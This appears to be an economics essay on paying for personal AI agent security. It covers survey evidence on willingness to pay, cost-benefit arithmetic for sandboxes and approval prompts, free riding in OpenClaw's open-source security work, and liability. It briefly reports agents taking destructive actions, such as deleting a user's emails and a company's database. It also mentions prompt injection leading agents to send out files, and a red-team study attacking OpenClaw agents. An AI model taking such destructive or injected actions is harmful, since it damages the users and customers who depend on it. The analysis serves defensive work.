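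Antivirus companies found ways to avoid the costs in the invented example. Computer makers installed trial versions on new machines, so the product reached people who had just spent money on a computer. Subscriptions renewed automatically, so the seller kept customers who never thought about the subscription again. Users also had few decisions to make. A program that steals passwords is unwanted on nearly every computer, so one list of known threats could serve millions of homes.

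Some risks from personal agents are much the same for every user, such as a skill that secretly sends files to a stranger or a control page open to the internet. A company could scan for both without knowing anything about the user. But a scanner could not have protected Summer Yue's inbox, because "delete these emails" is a legitimate command that her agent issued at the wrong time. To catch it, the product would need access to her instructions, and would have to interrupt her whenever it couldn't tell whether a command matched them.

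Another way to sell protection is to attach it to a convenience, as password managers do. They save users time every day by filling in passwords, even for people who hardly think about security. A control that mostly slows an agent down lacks that appeal. A product that let someone leave an agent running overnight without worrying might have more, because the user would get more use out of the agent in return for accepting limits on it.

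Any company selling protection to OpenClaw users also has to compete with free tools. NemoClaw is free, and so is the scanning skill that Zheng and colleagues wrote for beginners. Antivirus companies faced the same problem when Microsoft built free protection into Windows in 2012. They survived partly by adding other services, such as identity monitoring, but many households now rely on what comes with the computer. Vendor-hosted agents have had protection built in from the start. Meta includes Sentinel in Muse, so users get a filter on the agent's actions without buying one separately.

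### Whether enterprise controls reduce harm

Selling security products only to firms matters less if the products don't work. Microsoft reported in its November update that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. This shows that firms use the product, but a registered agent can still delete a database. The launch announcement includes praise from NTT DATA, a large customer, but no figures on accidents or thefts prevented.

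Comparing firms that buy these products with firms that don't would be a misleading way to judge whether the products work. Buyers probably run more agents and worry more about them. Logging also lets buyers notice incidents that other firms miss, so their recorded accidents could rise after they buy a product even if it works.

Some functions are easier to judge because staff can test an enforced limit directly. For example, a network filter that allows only approved addresses would stop an agent from sending files to an unknown server in response to an injected instruction.

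Such a filter would probably not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent sent its command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, which any sensible list of approved addresses would have included. Giving the agent its own managed identity would not have removed the powerful token that Crane had left in an unrelated file. An approval rule would have helped only if it covered requests to Railway.

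A firm with many teams could measure the effect of runtime blocking by turning it on for a random half of them and comparing the number of harmful actions in each half. The firm would have to count these actions using something other than the new product's logs, such as help desk requests to restore lost files, because otherwise the teams with better monitoring would seem to have more accidents.

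## What individuals would pay for protection

A firm with many teams can measure whether a control prevents harm before paying for more of it, but a solo user with one agent has to decide without that evidence. How much that user would give up for protection affects whether a company can profitably sell it and whether people use the free controls, which take time to set up.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up, in money or effort, to get something. It differs from concern, which people can express without giving anything up, and from the ability to judge quality, which they need to pick a product worth paying for. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured all three among 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a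 plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trains its models on what they type, so even those willing to pay for privacy might not have known which product to buy.

Knowing the training policy also predicted protective behaviour better than concern did. People who knew the policy used, on average, 0.34 more of the five protective tools Zou asked about, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. These are correlations, and people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

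### What surveys about agents leave unasked

Several surveys about agents come from companies in the payments business, so they deal mostly with shopping. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,000 adults in the US and UK and found that 55% were uncomfortable with agents making purchases for them, and 73.9% expected strong safeguards, such as a one-time password, for every transaction (Russell, *Survey*). The payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 consumers in five European countries. Half would not trust an agent with their card details, though 24.2% would let one complete a purchase of 50 to 100 pounds or euros (Salivio, 2026, *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details*).

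The research firm Forrester came closer to asking about a safety control in an April survey of online adults in the US, UK and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable letting an agent buy and pay on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance (*Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*). People may place little value on a spending limit, or they may value it but want more protection before they let an agent pay.

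The public accounts of these surveys paraphrase the questions, and Forrester's doesn't give the number of respondents. None of them includes a price. Nobody seems to have asked the people who want a one-time password for every transaction how many they would be willing to type in a day, or what they would pay to protect their contacts from their own agent. The respondents are also mostly the wrong people to ask, because people who are uncomfortable with agents probably won't run one, and those who do are likely to be less worried than average.

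*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. For each of nine everyday tasks, such as booking travel, participants entered how many dollars they would pay for an automated version, as a single purchase and as a monthly subscription. The median monthly answer was $5, and 30.5% of answers were zero. By contrast, 71% of US adults in a YouGov survey would not pay extra for AI assistant features, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*. The results are compatible because YouGov's respondents included people with no interest in AI.

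Both surveys measured what people would pay for the agent's services, not for protection from the agent. Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words how the AI should do each task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what it did, far below the share of Riskified's respondents who expected safeguards. Part of the difference is because many of the tasks involved no payment, but people also seem much more likely to ask for a safeguard when a survey question mentions one.

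No published experiment seems to have measured what people would pay for a sandbox, an approval prompt or a spending limit for an agent. In the closest experiment involving AI, which is part of Zou's study, participants chose six times between two hypothetical assistant plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company or elsewhere would read the conversations, whether the provider would train on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

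Zou estimated how strongly each feature affected people's choices and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar price increase. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while keeping human reviewers out made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. People would therefore pay an estimated $11.20 a month for no human review, $6.46 for no sponsored answers and $2.97 for no training.

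For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. An agent with access to a mailbox handles a lot of sensitive material, so its users might pay similar amounts for privacy. But unlike a sandbox, these features restrict what the provider does with the data, not what the agent can do. The provider also does all the work of supplying them. Zou also excluded the "neither" answers from the calculation, so the amounts apply only to people who would choose a plan.

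### Prices for safer household devices

Research on connected household devices comes closer to pricing security itself. In *What is security worth to consumers?*, Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020) used contingent valuation, which means asking people directly what they would pay. They told each of 971 UK adults the normal price of one device and asked "how much more would you be willing to pay" for better built-in security. Half of the conditions offered a 50% improvement, measured by the number of security incidents a year, and half offered 90%.

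| Device | Normal price | Average extra amount for security | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £64 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50 | 28% |
| Smart TV | £500 | £69 | 14% |

These amounts are large, but they didn't clearly depend on how much protection was offered. A 90% reduction in incidents prevents almost twice as much harm as a 50% reduction, so it should be worth nearly twice as much. Participants offered the 90% reduction tended to give higher amounts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blythe and colleagues suggest that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, or that the percentages meant little to participants who didn't know how many incidents to expect. Many participants may have been putting a price on better security in general rather than on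 a specific reduction.

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to give people a financial reason to answer honestly. They told 130 US participants that a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector was about to go on sale and that they would receive a discount coupon for it. In one table, each row offered a choice between a $35 coupon for a version without security updates and a coupon for a version with automatic updates. The second coupon was worth $35 in the first row and fell by $5 a row to $10. Someone who chose the updates when that coupon was worth $20 but not when it was worth $15 was willing to give up between $15 and $20 for them. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice, so participants who answered falsely could end up with the coupon they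 wanted less. The device did not actually exist, and everyone received $10 and an explanation.

Participants would pay about $12 more for automatic updates than for no updates, and about the same amount more for a password than for no access control. They would pay about $6 more for automatic updates than for ones they had to install themselves, although about a third preferred manual updates. They recognised that multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, was safer than a password alone, but they would not pay more for it, mainly because it was less convenient. People seem to value protection more when it saves them work, so they may not pay much for controls that interrupt them all day while they use an agent.

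In a second phase, 50 participants compared a speaker whose label listed good practices on five points with one whose label listed bad practices on all five. They would pay about $38 more for the speaker with good practices. The first group's values for the same five improvements add up to about $62. A company that bundles five controls therefore probably can't charge five times what it could charge for one.

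### Why stated amounts can exceed real payments

People answering a hypothetical question don't have to give up other things to pay the amount they name, so they name higher prices than they would actually pay, an effect called hypothetical bias. They can also give nonsensical answers, such as the $200,000 that one participant in Wheeler and colleagues' survey entered for a one-time task. Answers like this make the median more informative than the average.

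The way a choice is presented can also raise the amount people will pay. In a study by Blythe and colleagues, people who ranked possible items for a security label before answering the price question would pay an average of £78 extra for a camera, compared with £53 among those who answered the price question first. The order made little difference for most of the other devices. For *IoT Marketplace*, Gopavaram and colleagues (2021) built two versions of an online shop with the same privacy ratings. One version framed the choice as paying for more privacy, and the other as accepting less privacy in return for something. People using the second version were more likely to pay extra for a device with a better rating, and the difference between the two versions was larger when people selected items without buying them.

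In *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, Ul Haque and Khan (2025) offered 265 US participants a place in a lottery for a $30 device. Participants could choose to have the device come with either a year of extra privacy controls, such as deleting stored data and opting out of data sharing, or $9.99, $19.99 or $29.99 in cash. Only 25.7% chose the controls, while 66.4% chose the cash and the rest stayed out of the lottery. The controls were more popular when the device was a camera (36%) than when it was a light bulb (16%), so people did respond to the risk.

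Someone who chose the cash may still have valued the controls, but at less than the amount offered. A person who valued them at $12, about what Emami-Naeini and colleagues found for one security feature, would have chosen the controls over $9.99 but taken the cash at both higher amounts.

However, people sometimes bid more than protection is worth even when they are spending real money. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, had 610 people bid for a label that would protect them from a data leak in the next round of an experiment. The label was worth at most 30 cents, because anyone could avoid the leak by using a standard service that paid 30 cents less. People who had chosen the riskier AI service bid about 35 cents on average. Participants who faced a random surcharge instead of a leak bid about as much, so a special dislike of leaks can't explain the overbidding.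 The stakes were also tiny, and people may be more careless with five cents than with $50.

All of this suggests that many people would pay something for a safer agent, perhaps a few dollars a month, if the protection took no effort. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure, because nobody in these studies was buying protection for an agent.

### When a control is worth its cost

Whatever people say they would pay, we can also ask what a control is worth to them. Suppose p is the chance that an agent causes harm in a given year, r is the share of that harm a control prevents, and L is what the harm would cost the user. The control prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year, so the user gains from it if

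p × r × L > cost

The cost includes money, setup time, interruptions and anything useful the agent can no longer do. If the harm would also cause other people a loss of E, society gains from the control when p × r × (L + E) exceeds the cost.

In a hypothetical case, an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing harm that would cost its user $2,000 and everyone else $3,000. A control that prevents 60% of this harm is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 a year to the user and 0.05 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $150 a year to society as a whole, including the user.

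Suppose the user's time is worth $20 an hour. A sandbox that takes two hours to set up costs $40. Answering twenty approval prompts a day for 250 days, at ten seconds each, takes about 14 hours and costs $278. The table adds a third control that costs a flat $100. Its figures are based on the assumption that all three controls prevent the same share of harm.

| Control | Cost in the first year | Net value to the user | Net value to society |
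|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | $40 | $20 | $110 |
| Control costing $100 | $100 | −$40 | $50 |
| Twenty prompts a day | $278 | −$218 | −$128 |

The user has enough reason to set up the sandbox without outside encouragement. The prompts take up time worth more than the harm they prevent, even counting everyone's losses. The $100 control is harder, because society as a whole would gain $50 from it but the user would lose $40. A well-informed user who cares only about their own losses would turn it down. Most people care somewhat about their friends and clients, but users in this example would have to give other people's losses at least 44% of the weight of their own before the control seemed worth buying.

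Small changes can reverse the result for the sandbox. If it stops the agent from doing one task that the user values at $5 a month, the median in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, that adds $60 a year to the cost, for a total of $100, and the sandbox is no longer worth it to the user. But a sandbox that works for three years without further attention prevents $180 of the user's losses for the same two hours of setup.

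A second control is also worth less than the first if both guard against the same harm. Once the sandbox has cut the yearly chance from 5% to 2%, another control that stops 60% of what remains is worth only $24 to the user. Controls against different accidents don't reduce each other's value, but each accident has its own, smaller p.

The rule treats a 5% chance of losing $2,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $100. Someone who couldn't pay their rent after losing $2,000 would sensibly spend more than the rule suggests, for the same reason people buy insurance. L also has to include losses without a market price, such as family photos.

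### Why ignoring security advice can be rational

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used similar arithmetic to defend users who ignore security advice. He considered an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes everyone longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

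He applied the same reasoning to PayPal. Its fraud losses came to about $8.8 million a year, or 13 cents for each of its 70 million active users. At the US minimum wage, 13 cents paid for about one minute of a user's time, so following all the security advice should have taken each user no more than about a minute a year. Banks also refunded most victims of online fraud, which left users even less to gain from being careful.

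Herley's method gives a limit on how many approval prompts an agent should show. At $20 an hour, the invented $2,000 loss equals 100 hours of the user's time. A control that prevents 60% of a 5% risk therefore saves an average of three hours a year, or 43 seconds per working day, which is enough time for about four ten-second prompts. Counting other people's losses as well raises the limit to about ten. Twenty a day would be too many in both cases, but four could be worthwhile if they cover the most dangerous actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and still prevent 60% of the harm. Users who approve nearly everything would get much less protection.

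Herley uses "externalities" mainly for the time users and banks spend on precautions and on cleaning up after attacks, rather than for losses to people who weren't involved. This matters for agents because his totals of money lost to fraud would leave out much of the harm to outsiders, such as the weekend PocketOS's customers spent without their bookings.

His argument also depends on current losses being a fair measure of what advice can save. That works for new advice, but less well for advice that many people already follow, because their precautions may be keeping losses low. Averages can also mislead, because some users have far more to lose than others. A hobbyist running an agent on a spare laptop may be right to ignore advice that a freelancer should follow if the freelancer's agent runs on a machine that holds a client's database.

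### When users don't know the odds

One objection is that users can't apply this rule because nobody knows p. Herley himself complained about how little data existed on how often attacks happened and how severe they were. Nobody has published a reliable accident rate for agents either.

A user can still use a control's cost to calculate how likely harm would have to be for the control to be worthwhile. With the invented numbers, the yearly chance of harm would have to be above 3.3% for the sandbox, 8.3% for the $100 control, and 23% for the twenty daily prompts. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1% and 10% can confidently reject the prompts but can't be sure about the other two. So the objection is strongest for controls with moderate costs, where leaving them off could be either sensible or a mistake.

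In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, fewer people chose an AI service when they didn't know the odds of a data leak. Some participants knew that the service carried a 30% chance of an extra charge, while others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. With known odds, about half chose the service, whether the charge came from a data leak or a random draw. With unknown odds, 56% chose it when the charge came from a random draw, 42% when it came from a leak of their preferences, and 34% when it came from a leak of details such as age and income.

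Not knowing the odds of a leak had much less effect on what people bid for the protective label. Those who used the AI service bid an average of 17.3 coins with known odds and 18.3 with unknown odds, a difference worth two cents. In this experiment, uncertainty about leaks led people to avoid the service more than to pay for protection. If people treat agents the same way, the most worried will stay away, and the remaining customers for safety controls will be people who think the risk is low or haven't thought about it.

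### When users can't see quality

Users often don't know how well a protection works. A company can promise that its filter stops 60% of attacks, but a home user has no practical way to check.

The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) to explain how a market can shrink when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Sellers know whether their car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price, so they withdraw, the average gets worse, and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case nobody sells a good car, although some buyers would have paid a fair price for one.

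The same could happen to filters that protect an agent from prompt injection. Suppose a working filter is worth $60 a year to each user and costs $40 to provide, while a useless one costs $5 to provide. If half of the filters on sale work and buyers can't tell which, a filter is worth $30 to them on average. Companies with working filters lose $10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only useless filters are left, they stop buying. The market has failed even though every user would have paid $50 for a filter that works.

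Research on connected devices suggests that the first condition for this, hidden quality, is common in security. Devices vary considerably in how secure they are, and consumers find it hard to tell which are better, according to *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020). In the second phase of the study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no security information than for one whose label disclosed bad practices. Fifteen of the 50 said they assumed an unlabelled device was much like others on the market. The maker of an insecure device therefore has a good reason to leave the label off.

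Buyers learn very little from experience about whether a filter works. With the invented numbers, a user has a 95% chance of getting through a year without harm with a useless filter, and a 98% chance with a working one. Even after ten years, 60% of people with useless filters would have had no harm, compared with 82% of those with working ones. Most buyers of the useless filter would have no complaint, and some buyers of the working one would believe it had failed them.

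A user can test an enforced limit directly and can check a backup by restoring a file from it. The quality of controls that have to recognise an attack is harder to judge, because an ordinary user can't produce a realistic range of attacks to test them with.

A trustworthy label would help with those, and the bids in Erlei and colleagues' experiment suggest that people would pay for one. But the label in the experiment was accurate by design. Erlei and colleagues point out that the privacy labels in Apple's app store don't always match what developers do with people's data. For a label on an agent's filter to be trustworthy, somebody would have to test the filter and retest it after major updates to the filter or the agent.

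Free controls have the same problem, because they still take time to set up. Someone deciding whether to spend two hours on an open-source sandbox knows as little about how well it works as someone deciding whether to spend $40 on a commercial one. They could read the code, but most hobbyists couldn't judge it, and checking it properly would take far longer than setting it up.

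## Who pays for the security of free, open-source agents

Checking the code of an open-source sandbox isn't worth a single hobbyist's time, but it could well be worth the effort for all of the software's users together. The work is a public good, so each user has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Free software depends on people who do such work anyway, and they take on some jobs more readily than others.

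### Why volunteers write features more readily than audits

A volunteer who writes a feature can use it the same day, and other users get it as a side effect. Vincent Koc, now chief architect at OpenClaw's foundation, told Cochran that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from non-developers with "a specific problem and a need." Brad Groux, another maintainer, works with Microsoft's products and started by looking for a Microsoft Teams plugin.

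The volunteer gets much less from an audit, a systematic search of the code for security flaws. An audit can take weeks, and if it goes well, the software works exactly as before. The volunteer's own agent becomes slightly safer, but everyone else who uses the software gets the same benefit without doing the work.

Finding a flaw brings a personal reward, because the finder can take credit for the published warning. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, calls each warning "a career trophy" on the project's blog. Start-ups gain publicity too. AISLE, whose AI system searches code for flaws, announced in February that it had supplied 15 of the 73 warnings published about OpenClaw, more than anyone else.

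Someone still has to check whether each report is true, write a fix that doesn't break other features, and test the new version. That work earns little credit, and Steinberger complains that the security industry "rewards disclosure, not repair."

### Varian's model of free riding

The economist Hal Varian worked out how much of this kind of work people will do voluntarily. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, supposes that each participant chooses an amount of effort x, pays c for each unit of it, and gains v if the system works. The probability that it works, P, rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If there are two participants and their efforts add up, the first can expect to gain

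v₁ × P(x₁ + x₂) − c₁ × x₁

The first participant stops adding effort when the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens when v₁ × P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁, where P′ is the rate at which P rises with effort. The second participant follows the same rule with their own v and c. If their ratios of v to c differ, the one with the higher ratio wants more total effort than the other and ends up doing all the work.

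Suppose that x days of review give a program a probability of x/(1 + x) of avoiding a serious breach for a year, and that each day costs $1,000. A year without a breach is worth $100,000 to one company and $60 to each of 10,000 hobbyists. No hobbyist will pay for even one day. The company pays for nine, which bring the probability to 90%, and stops because a tenth would be worth only $909 to it. A second company with the same amount at stake wouldn't pay for a tenth day either, for the same reason.

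The company and the hobbyists together have $700,000 at stake and would gain from 25 days of review. If every hobbyist paid $1.60, they could buy the missing 16 days, and each would get about $3.70 worth of extra safety. They don't, because each would gain more by letting the other 9,999 pay.

Security doesn't always depend on everyone's combined effort. Varian compares some systems to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and others to a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters. A free sandbox is like the highest wall, because one good sandbox is enough for everybody. Whoever gains most from it relative to the cost will probably build it, as Nvidia did with NemoClaw.

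ClawHub, the repository of skills, is closer to a system whose security depends on its least careful member, because one malicious skill can undo everyone else's care. When being careful is a greater burden for some people than for others, this kind of system becomes less reliable as more people join, because it is more likely that one of them will find the burden too great. OpenClaw itself had nearly 3,000 contributors within eight months, according to Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, a machine-written summary of a talk he gave.

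In Varian's model, one party does all the work when the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, yet OpenClaw's foundation reports working with more than 30 organisations. The most likely explanation is that they aren't all paying for the same thing. Varian's participants care only about whether the system works, but a sponsor may care mainly about whether it works for the sponsor's own customers, and may also want publicity or a voice in the project. How much a hobbyist benefits then depends on how much their needs overlap with the sponsor's.

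### From one developer's expense to a foundation

Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had previously run a software company for 13 years, published OpenClaw's first code on 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the project had 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Steinberger was acting as his own legal and security team and nearly deleted the project.

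He was also paying for it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he puts his losses at $10,000 to $20,000 a month, while Fortune puts the server cost at up to $10,000. The losses were partly his choice, because he passed all the sponsorship money on to developers whose free software OpenClaw uses. He didn't expect donations to be enough, and said "Yeah, good luck" about relying on them.

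Investors would have funded a company, but Steinberger had already run one and didn't want to do it again. He also foresaw a conflict of interest. If a volunteer contributed an audit log, the company would be tempted to keep it for a paid version. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI, which already sponsored OpenClaw, and that the project would move to a foundation. This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026) describes a plan under which he would keep control of the project's direction.

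The foundation launched in July 2026 as a US non-profit with ten paid staff, six of them engineers. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as its other major donors. Other companies provide staff. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub, and Red Hat's OpenClaw team includes a core maintainer. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, although he works for one of the donors.

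The University of Michigan also has a financial interest in the project. *U-M launches Institute for Agentic Computing* (2026) reports that the university's endowment is a founding investor in Lobster Compute. This is almost certainly the same company as the donor. It plans to commercialise agent technology and spend part of its capital supporting the OpenClaw community. Two of the four named donors are therefore financially linked, and both stand to gain if businesses built on OpenClaw do well.

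The launch announcement doesn't state a budget or the share that goes to security. If the ten salaries average $100,000, they cost $1 million a year, more than four times Steinberger's upper estimate of what he was losing. Even full accounts might not show how much the security work costs, because much of the support for it comes as lent engineers, free tools and computing time that the foundation doesn't pay for.

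### A dozen security reports a day

Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw on GitHub, or almost twelve a day. By Steinberger's count, the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, 95 were invalid. Some listed the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, though it is designed to do that. At an hour each, checking the invalid reports would have taken almost 19 forty-hour weeks. According to Summify's account of the talk, many reports were AI-generated and poorly tested, and they took up months.

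Proposed code changes also arrived in large numbers. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told Cochran that some contributors ran "automated software factories" and opened hundreds of proposals each. Others copied people's proposals to build up a record of accepted work, which the maintainers had treated as a sign of trustworthiness. AI has made it easy to write a change or report a flaw, but someone the project trusts still has to decide what to accept. The maintainers now use AI for some of the sorting and reviewing, and a written description of OpenClaw's intended behaviour helps them close bad reports faster.

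The maintainers partly decide what counts as invalid, though. Steinberger objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He writes that they disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". His objection about the guardrails is fair, but OpenClaw's sandbox and approval prompts are off by default.

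### The Trail of Bits audit

In September the project reported on an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of that report, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. Version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release 2026.7.33 include fixes for everything that needed action.

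The audit came through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for free software, so the foundation apparently didn't have to pay for it. OpenAI says Trail of Bits initially assigned its whole security research organisation to the programme. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that hundreds of bugs were found across 19 projects in the first week.

AI models help find the flaws, but engineers check the findings before they reach the maintainers, then help write and test repairs. This relieves maintainers of the work that volunteers are least inclined to do. The maintainer of another project, quoted by Trail of Bits, said the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had been audited the year before and countless people had since scanned its code with AI. Trail of Bits presumably chose a favourable quotation, so this result may not be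 typical.

Several of OpenClaw's flaws involved permissions that it checked but then failed to apply. A restriction might not carry over to the next step of a task, or the check might cover one resource while the action affected another. The audit also showed that OpenClaw needed to keep checking permissions during long tasks, so that withdrawing an agent's access would take effect at once.

That last repair could help anyone who needs to cut off a misbehaving agent. Better enforcement of restrictions helps only users who have set some, so it does little for a solo user on the default settings.

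An audit also can't cover every way of running the program. According to Summify, OpenClaw has about 9,500 configuration options. If just 20 of them were on-off switches that affected one another, auditors would have more than a million combinations to test.

### Whom the money makes a project answer to

| Source of money | Whom the project has to satisfy | Example among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small donations | Many donors, none with much influence | OpenClaw in early 2026, though Steinberger covered the losses |
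| Corporate sponsorship | A few companies that can withdraw money or staff | OpenClaw since July 2026 |
| Paid hosting | Subscribers, who can leave | AI.com's version of OpenClaw, as advertised in February |
| Paid enterprise edition | Corporate buyers | Microsoft Scout, built on OpenClaw's technology |
| Outside investment, including venture capital | Investors who expect a return | Lobster Compute, a business connected to OpenClaw |
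| Public grants | A government body and the terms of its grant | No clear example |

In principle, paid hosting fits solo users' interests best, because they are the customers. AI.com's founder, Kris Marszalek, advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw", but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name. A hosting company can use the foundation's fixes without paying for them. Any protections it builds for its service help only its subscribers unless it publishes them.

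An enterprise edition creates the conflict that Steinberger wanted to avoid. According to OpenClaw's release notes, version 2026.8.1 of the free software expanded its audit records to include decisions about the agent's use of tools. A company with a paid edition might well have reserved that addition for paying customers. Investors also press companies to grow. According to Summify's summary, rivals with venture capital moved ahead while OpenClaw spent months on security.

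Governments pay for little of the security work on free, open-source agents. OpenClaw took part in the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which trains maintainers in security and gets its money mainly from companies. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is a partner of the fund but does not finance it.

A pooled fund can reduce a sponsor's control over the work. The programming language Rust has one, funded by Google, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and others. *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence* (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026) lists six people whose maintenance work it will support for at least a year. The Rust project chose them, so no single sponsor can easily direct the money towards a feature it wants. OpenClaw's foundation can pool cash in the same way, but the engineers lent by Tencent and Red Hat still answer to those companies.

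### Do sponsors steer the work towards firms?

Steinberger concedes part of this charge. He writes that most of the hardening "targets multi-user threats most users never hit", and that some of it removed features for people running OpenClaw on a single machine. Red Hat's stated aims also support the charge. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) lists them as enterprise readiness, governance and runtime security. The foundation has also convened a council on enterprise deployment.

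But the timing suggests that donors' money wasn't the main reason OpenClaw moved towards firms' needs, because Steinberger was describing work from the months before the foundation's launch. He says the work was done because people who do face multi-user threats were already running OpenClaw in production. Researchers were also sending in a dozen reports a day, which the maintainers had to deal with whoever was paying. Engineers lent by firms may have had more influence, since Nvidia and Tencent were already supplying staff in those months.

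Solo users also push back, but often against restrictions. According to Cochran, users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on the agent's workspace. Sponsors can't be blamed for a permissive default that users asked for. Hobbyists who never file a complaint or open the settings probably have the least influence.

Someone could test the claim by sorting OpenClaw's security changes by who paid for them and whether they protect a single user on default settings. If sponsored engineers' changes helped such users less often than volunteers' changes from the same months, that would be good evidence of steering. The code is public, but finding out who paid for each change would take some effort.

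### What reaches a solo user by default

| Improvement | Who supplied or supported it | What a solo user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs from the audit | OpenAI and Trail of Bits | Install the update |
| Automatic tests of proposed changes | Blacksmith, which provides computing capacity | Install the update |
| Malware scans of skills on ClawHub | VirusTotal | Nothing |
| Moderation of ClawHub | Tencent and the software company Convex | Nothing |
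| Safer references to credentials | Atlassian and other firms pushed for better handling of secrets | Move each credential over |
| Guardian, which checks individual actions | OpenAI | Connect Codex and use a GPT model |
| NemoClaw's sandbox | Nvidia | Install it |

Users get safer OpenClaw code and skills with little or no effort, but they have to choose the improvements that limit what the agent itself can do. Sponsorship has therefore probably protected users more from software flaws and malicious skills than from accidents like Summer Yue's, where an agent with every permission it needed did the wrong thing.

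Keeping the skill repository safe also takes continuing work. OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal partnership as a step towards safer skills, but people still have to correct the mistakes automated checks make. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills an automated check had wrongly flagged.

### A project with a $1,000 grant

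Few free agent projects are likely to have anything like this support. For example, pgbot, which provides tools for agents that work with the widely used database program Postgres, received one of the 35 grants of $1,000 listed in *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2026). It is not a personal agent itself, and it may have other income. Still, $1,000 would have covered Steinberger's early losses for at most three days, and it would buy one day of review at the price in the invented example.

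Lesser-known projects also attract less free help. Trail of Bits describes its targets as critical software, and finding a flaw in OpenClaw brings more recognition than finding one in a program with 200 users. A small project avoids most of the false reports, but it probably misses out on many of the real ones too.

Varian's analysis of attackers is somewhat reassuring for such projects. If the attacker's costs are higher relative to the potential gain than the defender's, the attacker gives up and a modest defence is enough. A thief gains little from a program with 200 users. But AI lowers the cost of searching for flaws, and an attacker who can scan thousands of small projects doesn't need much from each one. Maintainers can use the same AI models to find flaws first, if they have time to check the results.

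## Who bears the loss when an agent does damage

A maintainer who misses a security flaw in free software rarely has to pay for the harm it causes. The victim bears the loss unless a contract, a payment rule or a court shifts it to someone else. Supporters of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, expect it to prevent damage as well as compensate victims. Having to pay for the damage would give the makers of agents a reason to build controls that prevent it, but only if the losses are shifted to them in practice.

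Three hypothetical losses help check this. In the first, an agent told to free up storage deletes a family's photos, which have no backup. In the second, a user asks for a desk chair under $200 and the agent buys one for $900. In the third, as in the earlier example of the freelance bookkeeper, a thief uses a leaked credential to send a client a false invoice, and the client pays $4,000. The agent could be OpenClaw on the user's own machine, or Muse or Dots on a company's servers.

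### What the licence and the terms leave to the user

OpenClaw's developers release it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. It provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and rules out claims for damages against the developers. A family whose photos OpenClaw deleted would probably get no compensation from the developers. This is a fairly natural arrangement, because the family paid them nothing that could cover the loss.

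The family could try to recover the loss from the other businesses involved. OpenClaw may have used one company's model, another company's server and a stranger's skill, each with its own terms. The family would have to show who was at fault, and each party could plausibly blame another or the family's own settings.

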